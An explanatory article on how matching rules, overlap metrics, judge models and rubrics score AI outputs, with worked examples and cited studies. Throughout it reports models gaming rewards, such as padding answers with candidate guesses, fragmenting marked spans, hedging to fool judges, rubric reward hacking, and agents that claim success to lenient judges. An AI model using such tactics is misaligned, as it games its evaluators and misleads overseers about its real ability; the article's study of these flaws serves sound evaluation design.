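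Models can learn to pad their answers when the training reward is a matching rule that does not penalise extra words. *ZeroSearch* (2025) describes a model, trained to answer questions with a search tool, that began to write very long answers to raise the chance of including the right one. The paper calls the reward exact match, but an answer with extra text cannot match exactly, so the rule was probably some form of substring match. The researchers switched to F1. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports the same behaviour in a model that names the emotions people express. Its scoring rule ignored synonyms, so extra emotion words did not lower the score and might match the reference. The researchers addressed this by penalising length.

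A length penalty may not be enough to stop a model from adding extra text to raise its recall score. In *MaskSearch* (2025), a model rewarded for token recall padded its answers with irrelevant material. A penalty made the answers much shorter, but the model still used the remaining space to list candidate answers. A reward from a judge model gave far better results, though a model also graded the answers in that comparison.

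Some benchmarks create the same incentive by design. For questions with several right answers, the LOFT benchmark's main measure gives credit if the output includes all of them. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) points out that this is a form of recall, so a system could name every entity it found without losing credit.

A judge model does not automatically solve the problem, because its instructions must specify how to grade a list. Ross and colleagues told their judge to accept the right answer "among a short list of items". By contrast, the grading prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as an example of an incorrect answer to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children.

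Without such an instruction, a judge may be lenient. The best judge in Ho and colleagues' study correlated only 0.35 with people on questions about jobs, where answers often name several jobs. For a question about what profession two men shared, the reference answer was "actor". A model answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", which the judge accepted and the human rejected. Its token F1 score would have been 0.22.

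### When to match strictly, and how to repair the rules

There are still good reasons to use exact match. It takes almost no compute and produces the same score for the same answer every time, even years later, when a company may have withdrawn the judge model that another method needs. Judge models also make errors that string comparison cannot. Thakur and colleagues found that many of the judges they tested sometimes rejected an answer identical to the reference. And when another program will read the output, an answer in the wrong format is a real failure, as in the earlier example of the database field.

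Exact match also errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. Ross and colleagues compared it with their judge on 171,228 answers. The two disagreed on 32.0%, and in every disagreement exact match had rejected an answer that the judge accepted. The judge was instructed to accept any answer that contained the reference, which made this result likely, but the result also fits a rule that accepts only answers that match the reference. An evaluator can therefore accept exact matches and send only the rest to a judge. Ho and colleagues did this and found little difference from judging every answer.

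The simplest fix is a list of accepted aliases. If the reference answers include "Rs. 19,000 crore", "nineteen thousand crore" and "190 billion rupees", exact match accepts all three. Without such a list, human testers in *Quasar* (2017) got no credit for entering "0" where the reference was "zero". Aliases can't cover answers written as full sentences, and short aliases can cause false matches under substring matching. The alias "US" appears inside "because" once the text is in lower case, so the rule should match whole words only.

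A second fix is to require one final answer in a set place, such as the closing "ANSWER: X" line described earlier, and compare only that answer with the references. The model can then write an explanation of any length elsewhere, but a final answer of "18,000 crore or 19,000 crore" scores zero.

Questions that call for a list need a different rule, one that charges for extra items:

- *ListQA* (2026) uses a judge model to mark each item as correct or incorrect, then computes precision and recall over the whole list. The resulting F1 had a correlation of 0.965 with human grading.
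- Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025), in *SEER*, pair each predicted phrase with at most one reference phrase, add up the scores of the pairs, and divide by the number of predictions or references, whichever is larger. One perfect match and one spare guess against a single reference would score 0.5.
- *ProtoQA* (2020) either caps the number of answers or stops counting after a fixed number of wrong ones.

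A length limit is the crudest fix, and it works best with a rule that allows only one final answer. A five-word limit stops a model from including the right answer somewhere in a long paragraph, but the model can still list several guesses, such as "Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra". The evaluator also has to state the limit in the prompt, because an unstated limit penalises models that explain their answers by default.

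## Counting partial overlap as a hit: text spans, code lines and time intervals

Some benchmarks ask a model to locate something, such as the lines of a program that contain a bug, the words in a summary that its source does not support, or the minutes when a machine was failing. A model rarely marks exactly the same region as the annotator, so the matching rule must set how much disagreement to allow. A lenient rule accepts near misses, but it may also accept marks so wide that they are useless.

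### Rules for comparing two regions

Suppose a model must mark a defect on lines 201 to 210 of a 400-line file. The strictest rule, exact boundaries, accepts only a mark that starts at line 201 and ends at line 210. An any-overlap rule accepts any mark that shares at least one line with the defect. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of lines in both regions divided by the number in either, and evaluators usually set a threshold, such as 0.5, that a mark must reach to count as a hit. A containment rule checks whether one region lies inside the other, for instance whether every marked line belongs to the defect. Line-level F1 is computed over individual lines, so it gives partial credit and needs no threshold. For text, evaluators compute F1 over words or characters.

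| Marked lines | Exact boundaries | Any overlap | Inside the defect | IoU | Line F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201–210 | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 203–212 | no | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 205 | no | yes | yes | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 151–250 | no | yes | no | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1–400 | no | yes | no | 0.025 | 0.05 |

IoU and F1 give line 205 and the 100-line block the same score because they penalise a mark that is ten times too small as much as one that is ten times too large. A developer would probably prefer the single line, which is enough to locate the bug, but someone removing patients' names from medical records would prefer the wide mark, because it covers all the text that must be removed.

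For one pair of regions, F1 equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two measures always rank marked regions in the same order. In *SHAM-Bench*, a benchmark for finding unsupported text, Huang and Lane (2026) therefore expect the two measures to rank models similarly. The rankings can still differ when scores are averaged over items. A model with IoUs of 0.5 and 0.5 on two items has the same average IoU as a model with 1 and 0, but its average F1 is 0.67 and the other model's is 0.50.

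### Accidental hits

Under an any-overlap rule, wide marks are much more likely to hit a defect by chance. A randomly placed window of w lines touches a defect of d lines in an N-line file with probability (w + d − 1)/(N − w + 1), provided the defect is at least w − 1 lines from both ends of the file. In a 400-line file with a 10-line defect, a random 10-line window touches the defect 4.9% of the time (19 positions out of 391), and a 100-line window touches it 36% of the time (109 out of 301). Marking the whole file always hits, with an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.025.

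A model can exploit this rule by marking only a few lines. If it marks every tenth line, 40 in all, it will touch any 10-line defect, so capping the total number of marked lines would not fix the rule.

An IoU threshold helps more, because a mark that contains all of a d-line defect can be at most d/t lines long at a threshold of t. For the 10-line defect, that is 20 lines at a threshold of 0.5 and 50 lines at 0.2. A low threshold still rewards some padding. If IoU has to exceed 0.2, a random 49-line window passes 11.4% of the time, compared with 3.3% for a 10-line window. At 0.5 the advantage is much smaller, with pass rates of 2.6% for a 19-line window and 1.8% for a 10-line one.

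Some rules divide the overlap by the length of the shorter region instead of by the union. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of two annotations, 60 and 40 characters long, that share 34 characters. The paper's criterion accepts this pair because the overlap is 85% of the shorter annotation, although the IoU is only 0.52. Under such a rule, a model would get a perfect score for marking either a single line inside the defect or the entire file.

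Research on locating bugs also has a measure that directly penalizes marking many lines. *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization* (2026) has models rank suspicious lines and computes the EXAM score, r/(N − 1), where r is the number of clean lines a developer would read before reaching the faulty one. If the model leaves out the faulty line, r is calculated as if the developer read the remaining lines in random order. For a 400-line program, listing every line in random order has the same expected score as listing none, 0.5, so a model gains nothing by padding its list.

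### Several marks for one defect

The evaluator also has to decide whether several marks on the same defect can each count as a hit. Suppose a model finds the only defect but also flags five harmless places. If the model marks the defect as one 10-line range, one of its six marks is correct, so precision is 0.17 and F1 is 0.29. If it marks the same lines as five two-line ranges and each counts as a hit, precision rises to 0.50 and F1 to 0.67, though the model has found nothing more.

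One-to-one matching prevents this by pairing each mark with at most one defect and each defect with at most one mark. Only one of the five fragments then counts as a hit and the other four become false positives, so F1 falls to 0.18. One-to-one matching therefore penalises the fragmentation that many-to-one matching rewards. Line-level F1 is the same whether the model marks the lines as one range or five.

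Fragmented output is common enough that developers clean it up. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find passages in research papers that answer a query. The model tended to produce a "shotgun" of short spans around the relevant words, so the researchers merged spans up to 20 characters apart and dropped any shorter than 10.

One-to-one matching does not by itself penalise a mark for being too long. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of language models that mark errors in translations, uses one-to-one matching as its main rule and gives full credit to a pair that shares a single character, so a 50-character mark around a 10-character error gets full credit. The paper compares this with a rule that gives credit in proportion to the overlap, under which the same mark would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2.

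A threshold can limit fragmentation even without one-to-one matching. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors in chatbot replies, counts a predicted span as a hit if its word-level IoU with any true span exceeds 0.2. Each fragment inside an error must then cover more than a fifth of it, so at most four non-overlapping fragments can match the same error.

### Point adjustment in anomaly detection

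An anomaly detector looks for abnormal stretches in a time series, a sequence of measurements such as a server's load each minute. Many evaluations of these detectors have used an any-overlap rule called point adjustment. If the detector flags at least one point in a true anomaly, the evaluator treats every point in that anomaly as flagged, then computes precision, recall and F1 over the whole series, point by point.

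Xu and colleagues introduced the method in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications* (2018). According to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the rationale is that a single alert during an incident may be enough for someone to react in time. But the adjustment can change a score greatly. In an example from *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023), the data contain one long anomaly, and a detector raises two short alarms, only one of them inside it. The detector's F1 is 0.17 when scored point by point and 0.95 after adjustment.

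Point adjustment counts every point in an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any one of them, so random guessing can score well. If a detector flags each point at random with probability q, its chance of hitting an N-point anomaly is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Suppose a series of 10,000 points contains one 300-point anomaly, and a detector flags 1% of points at random. It has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of a hit. After a hit, adjustment gives it 300 true positives and no false negatives. About 97 of the 9,700 normal points are false positives, so F1 is 600/(600 + 97), or 0.86. Scored point by point, the same detector has about 3 true positives, 97 false positives and 297 false negatives, for an F1 of 0.015.

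A high adjusted score is much easier to get by luck on a benchmark with long anomalies. If the anomaly had 30 points, the same random detector would hit it only 26% of the time and score about 0.38 when it did.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) made this problem widely known in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*. They showed, mathematically and by experiment, that random anomaly scores could match or beat the best published methods after point adjustment. Even without the adjustment, an untrained model did about as well as existing methods, so part of the field's apparent progress was doubtful under either scoring rule.

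Gim and Min (2023) repeated the comparison in *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function*. On MSL, a dataset of telemetry from a Mars rover mission, random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.907, while two trained detectors reached 0.760 and 0.829. A third, Anomaly Transformer, scored highest at 0.943. But its F1 was only 0.191 when each point was scored separately, the same as for random scores. Since 10.5% of the points are anomalous, a detector could get about 0.19 by flagging every point.

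### Replacements for point adjustment

Point adjustment causes this inflation by weighting hits and false alarms unequally. One lucky flag becomes 300 correct points, while a false alarm elsewhere counts as one wrong point. An evaluator can still accept one alert as a detection and avoid the inflation by counting differently.

One option is to count events. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a segment-wise F1, which treats each anomaly as one event that the detector either finds or misses. Each unbroken run of flags that touches no anomaly counts as one false alarm. Another option is the composite F1, which Sørbø and Ruocco include in their review. It calculates recall over events and precision over points. The table applies these rules to the 10,000-point series, assuming the random detector flags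 three points in the anomaly. It also includes PA%K, which applies point adjustment to an anomaly only if the detector flags at least K% of its points.

| What the detector flags | Point by point | Point-adjusted | PA%K, K = 20 | Segment-wise | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of points at random | 0.015 | 0.86 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Every point | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Only the first point of the anomaly | 0.007 | 1.00 | 0.007 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
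| The second half of the anomaly | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The segment-wise rule penalizes scattered guessing but gives a perfect score to a detector that flags the entire series as one long event. The composite rule penalizes both, but it still gives the same score to an immediate alarm and one that arrives halfway through the anomaly.

Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K. *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) explains that K = 0 gives ordinary point adjustment, while at K = 100 a single missed point blocks the adjustment. To avoid choosing one value of K, the paper computes F1 at several values and takes the area under the resulting curve.

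PA%K works well against random guessing when anomalies are rare, but less well when they are common. A random detector can pass the K = 20 threshold by flagging slightly more than 20% of all points. In the example series, where 3% of points are anomalous, this would give it an F1 of about 0.24. If 10.5% were anomalous, as in MSL, it could get about 0.54. In Gim and Min's tests on MSL, random scores got 0.475 under PA%K with K = 20, just ahead of the best trained detector's 0.474.

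PA%K also penalises a detector that raises one prompt alarm and then stops. Gim and Min instead multiply the credit for a detected anomaly by a factor d for each time step of delay. In their small examples, a detector that flagged only the start of an anomaly scored 0.222 under PA%K and 0.933 with d = 0.7. A detector that flagged more points but started late scored 0.933 under PA%K and 0.347 with d = 0.7. This method rewards early detection, but random guessing can still score well. On SMAP, a dataset of satellite telemetry, random anomaly scores got 0.312 with d = 0.7, ahead of all three trained detectors.

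Range-based recall splits the credit for each anomaly into parts. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) describes an existence score, which is 1 if any flag overlaps the anomaly, and other terms that depend on the overlap. In the usual version, the evaluator gives existence a weight α and the rest to the share of the anomaly that the detector covered, reduced if the coverage is in pieces. If the detector flags three separate points of the 300-point anomaly and the formula divides the overlap term by the number of pieces, recall is 1 at α = 1, about 0.50 at α = 0.5 and about 0.003 at α = 0. The evaluator can set the leniency openly, but scores from papers that use different weights are not comparable.

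The affiliation metric assigns each moment to the true anomaly nearest in time. For precision, it scores a flag by how much closer it is to that anomaly than a random flag would tend to be. For recall, it does a similar calculation from the anomaly to the nearest flags. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) reports the metric among several others and notes that it has no parameters to set. The metric rewards near misses, but a random flag already gets about half the credit for precision. In *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026), a stress test of these replacements, a random detector reached an affiliation F1 of 0.681.

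A detector usually gives each moment a score, and volume-under-the-surface (VUS) metrics avoid choosing a threshold above which that score counts as a flag. Trying every threshold produces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under it summarises the detector's performance. VUS-PR repeats the calculation while widening the edges of the true anomalies by different amounts, then combines the areas. *PaAno+* (2026) writes this as a double integral over the threshold and the amount of widening, δ, which runs from 0 to a maximum Δ. The evaluator still has to choose Δ, and a larger Δ gives more credit for flags outside the labelled anomaly.

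None of these metrics suits every purpose. In *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) listed nine properties that a metric should have, such as rewarding earlier alarms and fewer redundant ones, and found that none of 37 existing metrics had all nine. But their framework assumes that the labels are correct. Someone who doubts exactly where the labels start and end could reasonably reject some of the properties, because an alarm counted as false for coming one minute before the labelled start might be a correct early detection.

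### The case for leniency

Much of the case for lenient matching is that if competent annotators disagree about where an error starts and ends, a rule that requires one annotator's exact boundaries partly measures luck. Belikova and Rykov (2026) tested this in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers evaluate hallucination detection, the task of finding false or unsupported statements in a model's output. They used 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps each annotator's spans separate, and scored one annotator's spans as a prediction against the text that most of the other annotators had marked.

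The held-out humans averaged an F1 of only 0.288 under exact matching, but 0.653 under character-level scoring. A benchmark that required exact boundaries would give a low score to a model that marked text as well as a person. Boundaries explain only part of the disagreement. In 22.3% of 6,280 pairs of annotations that differed, both annotators marked the same number of spans and one annotator's spans lay inside the other's. In many of the remaining pairs, the annotators may have disagreed about which statements were wrong as well as how much text to mark.

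Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1 for cases where an annotator marks a whole phrase and a model marks only the incorrect word within it. Precision is the share of predicted spans that lie entirely inside a true span, and recall is the share of true spans that contain at least one predicted span. When the researchers changed the reference to all text marked by any of the other annotators, the held-out annotators' score rose from 0.410 to 0.750 on this measure and fell from 0.288 to 0.071 on exact matching, even though their spans were the same.

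Span Coverage F1 strongly favours short marks. A prediction that extends one character past the true span counts as a miss, while a single character marked inside the span counts as a full hit. In one test, predictions that marked one character in each true span covered 3.1% of the true text on average and scored a perfect 1.000, compared with a character-level IoU of 0.031. Those predictions required knowing where the errors were, but a model could also exploit the rule without knowing. If a third of the words in a reply are wrong, marking the first letter of every word as a separate span gives a precision of 0.33, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.50. Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting the measure beside one that depends on the amount of overlap.

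Counting any overlap as a hit in *SHAM-Bench* probably overstates how many errors GPT-5-mini recognised. The model's marks overlapped 7,542 of the benchmark's 10,066 true spans (74.9%), although its word-level F1, averaged over tasks, was only 0.498. Huang and Lane conclude that many apparent errors come from disagreement about boundaries, which would support lenient scoring. But when the model's marks were too long, they exceeded the true span by 23 words on average. The average reply in the benchmark had only 97 words, about 10 of them hallucinated, so marks that long will overlap some errors by accident.

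*JuICE* tests how much overlap should count as a match. The researchers had a language model use written explanations of each predicted span and true span to judge whether the two referred to the same problem. They then compared IoU thresholds against those verdicts, and 0.2 reproduced them best, with an F1 of 0.79. This suggests that spans can differ a lot and still identify the same error. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the models under test, so human verdicts would have been a better standard.

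The choice of threshold made little difference to the ranking in *JuICE*, because most models' scores fell at a similar rate as the threshold rose. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can diagnose bugs in distributed systems. It scores how well they locate a bug mainly by coverage of labelled blocks of code, and uses coverage of individual lines as a stricter check. Scores were lower by line, but the same kinds of bugs were hardest under both measures.

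Rankings are less stable when systems differ in how much they mark. Recski and colleagues tested several systems on 100 query-passage pairs, giving some systems a prompt that encouraged broad selections. The table gives their results as percentages.

| System | Word-level F1 | Predicted spans wholly inside true ones | True spans wholly covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' small model | 53.6 | 27.3 | 35.9 |
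| GLM-5 | 48.7 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
| Mistral Small, default prompt | 46.9 | 43.9 | 17.9 |
| Mistral Small, broad prompt | 46.6 | 27.7 | 48.7 |
| Nemotron, broad prompt | 40.7 | 29.9 | 59.0 |

A different system scores best on each measure. The two Mistral rows show the effect of response policy most clearly because they differ only in the prompt. The broad prompt barely changed word-level F1, but it lowered containment by 16 points and raised coverage by 31. An evaluator could make either prompt look much better by reporting only containment or only coverage. The test set has only 78 true spans, so small gaps between systems mean little, but the changes in containment and coverage are large.

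Overlap measures can also reward wide marking when the true regions are large. If a fraction p of the text is wrong, marking all of it gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). That is 0.05 for the 10-line defect but 0.64 when 46.6% of the text is wrong. In one set of summaries in *SHAM-Bench*, an average of 46.6% of words are hallucinated, and PsiloQA, a detector that tends to mark too much, scored 0.547. It scored 0.053 on another set of summaries, with 3.0% of words hallucinated.

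### What exact boundaries punish

Exact matching removes the advantage of marking wide spans but penalises useful answers. Recski and colleagues describe a passage with two relevant spans of 45 characters each, separated by 10 irrelevant characters. A system that marks all 100 characters scores zero under exact matching, though its word-level precision is 0.9 and its recall is 1.

A near miss also counts against the model twice, as a false positive for the mark and a false negative for the region it failed to match. Suppose a file has three defects. One model marks the first exactly and the other two with boundaries one line off, so it has one true positive, two false positives and two false negatives, for an F1 of 0.33. Another model marks only the first defect, so it has no false positives and an F1 of 0.50. The rule therefore gives a higher score to the model that found less, which is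 a bias if the benchmark is meant to measure how well models find defects.

*Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) gives partial credit by reporting line-level precision, recall and F1 alongside exact matching, on the grounds that finding some of the faulty lines still narrows a developer's search. But *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) points out that F1 gives zero to any marked span that misses the error completely, however long it is. A model that is unsure where an error is therefore loses nothing on that item by making a wrong span longer, and might gain credit if the longer span happens to overlap the error.

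Strict boundaries might also favour models trained on data from the same annotators, because the models could learn the annotators' habits of marking whole phrases or single words. But differences in boundaries within a sentence cannot be the main reason a detector trained on the RAGTruth dataset does better on RAGTruth's summaries than on those from another dataset, FaithBench. In *SHAM-Bench*, its word-level F1 is 0.835 on RAGTruth and 0.323 on FaithBench, and the gap is about as large when Huang and Lane score whole sentences (0.845 against 0.349).

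Scoring by sentence instead of by word changes the overall ranking. At the word level, the detector trained on RAGTruth leads GPT-5-mini by 0.518 to 0.498. At the sentence level, where an overlap of any size marks the whole sentence, GPT-5-mini leads by 0.691 to 0.638. The sentence-level comparison is closer to actual use if an editor will reread every flagged sentence. If software will delete the marked words automatically, the boundaries matter, because a mark that is too short leaves part of the error in place and one that is too long removes correct text.

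## Grading by model judges and rubrics

Rules that compare strings or regions cannot grade a medical consultation or a summary of a court case, because a good answer may share few words with any reference. Evaluators usually have a judge model grade such answers. Its grades depend on its instructions, its ability and what it can check the answer against, so it can introduce biases that string rules do not have.

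### How a judge grades

In reference-based grading, or answer matching, the judge sees the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers agree. In rubric-based grading, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion on a list, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance", and a program adds up the points. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and each model's score is its win rate.

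Grading methods differ in how much discretion they leave the judge. A judge has little to decide when it checks an answer against the reference "Canberra", but when it compares two travel guides to Canberra, it has to weigh accuracy, detail, length and style, so its own tendencies influence the result more.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Let θ be a model's true accuracy, q₁ the share of right answers the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong answers it rejects. The model's expected score is then θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, so the expected score is 0.3 + 0.6θ. A model with a true accuracy of 40% scores 54%, and one with 90% scores 84%. The judge's errors raise the weaker model's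 score, lower the stronger model's, and shrink the gap from 50 points to 30.

A judge's accuracy alone does not show whether its errors are mostly false passes or false failures. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 recorded runs of computer-using agents. Human annotators had labelled 43% of the runs as successes. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, shows the success rate each judge would report.

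| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 80.9% | 87.2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 95.5% | 74.0% | 56% |

The two judges are almost equally accurate, but the success rate from one is close to the true rate, while the rate from the other is 13 points too high.

Accuracy can also make a lenient judge look good. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a study of judges that check code, 80.4% of the solutions were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have been 80.4% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of the two middle columns in the table above, would have been 50%.

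Model judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge given the official answers to legal questions agreed with human graders 88.3% of the time. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, so it scored the model at 62.1%, while the humans scored it at 72.0%. Some of the rejected answers were correct but less specific than the official ones. By contrast, 60% to 65% of the errors by the best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026) came from accepting wrong solutions.

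An evaluator who measures q₁ and q₀ on a sample with human labels can solve for the true accuracy, θ = (score + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1). This turns the 54% in the first example back into 40%. But the correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model. If the judge accepts more wrong answers when they are long, the evaluator needs separate rates for models that write short answers and models that write long ones.

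A judge may also refuse to grade a reply. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, the safety filter of one judge, Fanar, disproportionately blocked replies that violated those rights. Dropping the ungraded items would raise the score of a model that often wrote such replies.

### Verbose, hedged and contradictory answers

Under substring match, a model can gain by listing several candidates. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested whether similar tactics work on a judge that has the reference answer. They took questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA, removed the options, and had GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B answer them in three or four sentences. The same models then answered again using three tactics:

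- A verbose version ran to 10 to 15 sentences.
- A hedged version was vague and could include several answers when the model was unsure.
- A contradictory version put the option that seemed most correct near the start and a wrong one near the end, and presented both as valid.

Four judges compared every answer with the reference. The tactics generally did not raise scores and often lowered them. The main exception was the smallest judge, Gemma-2-2B, which was so lenient on GPQA that it sometimes gave a whole set of answers full marks. Hedging also showed a few small gains with another judge, Qwen3-4B.

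Some of the lost marks were deserved. The hedging prompt told the model it did not need to be accurate. In the paper's example, the ordinary answer says that certain wavelengths are one-ninth as long as hydrogen's, while the hedged answer says only that they are shorter. The experiment is good evidence that vagueness does not raise scores, but weaker evidence about a model that gives its best answer and adds one plausible alternative. Khatore and colleagues also used the same prompts for every question, and a model trained against a particular judge might find wording that scores better.

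The judges gave either a binary verdict or a grade from 0 to 1. On GPQA, hedging raised an answer's score in at most 9.4% of cases under binary verdicts, compared with 13.0% to 48.9% under grades. Khatore and colleagues conclude that binary verdicts are more robust. This measure exaggerates the difference, because it counts a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 as a success and ignores every answer whose score fell. Binary verdicts remove small gains like that one, but they don't change the average effect much. Across the 16 combinations of judge, model and question type reported in the paper, hedging lowered scores by about 0.14 standard deviations on average under both formats.

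### Leniency, self-preference and order

Judges did much worse in *OSReward*, where they had no reference. Each judge read an agent's reasoning and actions, looked at the last five screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed its task. Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and two-thirds of all errors were acceptances of an unfinished task. The strongest judges were also lenient, with about two wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection. On 284 hard runs, 70% of which were failures, the best judge was right 69.7% of the time, about as often as a judge that rejected every run would be.

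Sun and colleagues attribute this leniency to the judges' reliance on the agent's own account. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, no more than the judges' random variation between runs. If that explanation is right, an agent that always reports success will outscore an equally capable one that reports when it has not finished, although the second is more useful. The evidence for this is indirect. Removing the text also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so the text helps judges more often than it misleads them.

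Judges may also favour their own answers. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the 80 open-ended questions of MT-Bench and graded all the answers, including their own, from 1 to 10. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first under its own grading but came last when the grades of all five judges were averaged. Self-preference may explain part of this, but Qwen barely distinguished between the models, scoring them all between 7.87 and 8.02. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support, it ranked itself last.

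Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a clearer case. On MindEval it gave itself 4.84 out of 5 and no other model more than 3.39. The five judges together also put Claude first, but by only 0.5 points. A judge's general leniency can also change with the task, so an evaluator cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from each judge's scores. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of the five on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval.

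When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far each position's share of wins was from one half. The distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so one position won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons. Rerunning Qwen would not have revealed the problem, because its verdicts were almost perfectly consistent from run to run.

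Evidence on whether model judges favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, at most 0.011 for any judge. However, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that adding harmless padding to answers produced a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for several MiniMax models. The two measures are on different scales. The padding test better shows whether a model can gain by adding words, because it changes length but not substance. In a correlation across ordinary answers, differences in quality can mask or mimic a bias towards length.

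Much of the contrast between these studies probably comes from what the judge can check the answer against. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested this directly with open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Six judges graded the same answers to 12 questions with the full rubric, with only the official answer, and with neither. The paper measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the judges.

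| What the judge had | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Scores also rose by 0.074 of full marks when judges did not have the official answer. In the main experiment, with 24 questions and full rubrics, Lin found no sign that judges favoured long answers or answers from their own model family. The study had no human graders, so the table shows how much the judges agreed, not whether they were right.

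The judge's ability matters as well. The judges in the matching, padding and order tests were all small models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen 3 8B, respectively). But a cheap judge may be enough when the reference is good, since frontier models in Lin's study gave nearly the same marks as cheaper ones.

### Using several judges

A panel of judges removes errors only to the extent that its members make different ones. In *OSReward*, a majority vote of the top three judges was about one point more accurate than the best single judge, at several times the cost. On 99% of the runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, but there is no way to tell from the vote which one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), another grader made 84 errors with high confidence, and the median verdict of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them.

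Panels are better at removing differences in leniency between judges. Zhu and colleagues rotate the judges so that each grades an equal share of the answers, which requires no more grading than using one judge. In simulations on MT-Bench with five verdicts per question, a single randomly chosen judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model 51% of the time, and rotation reduced this to 20%. The full panel's ranking was the standard, so any bias that all five judges share remains. To reduce position bias, evaluators can show each pair of answers in both orders and average the results.

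### What rubrics reward

*ExecRubrics* (2026) describes the usual rubric score as the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. Criteria with negative weights subtract points. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. Answer A meets eight of them but contains four false statements, and answer B meets six and contains none. A wins 8 to 6 if false statements carry no penalty, but loses 4 to 6 if each one subtracts a point. Any penalty above half a point per false statement puts B ahead.

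Most rubrics contain few such penalties. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could go wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something. Only 8.6% depended on whether the answer's content was true or on the absence of something undesirable. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

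Even a negative criterion can encourage a model to write more. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces part of a HealthBench rubric for a question about neck pain. The rubric deducts five points from an answer that does not advise the user to seek help if certain symptoms appear or worsen, and a model can avoid this loss by adding a sentence.

A longer answer can therefore score more points without being better. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to maximise its rubric score and compared it with the original model on medical prompts. Judges with the rubric favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while the same judges without the rubric favoured the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. These judgments also came from language models, so they could reflect a bias against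 long answers. However, the fall in factual correctness is harder to explain that way.

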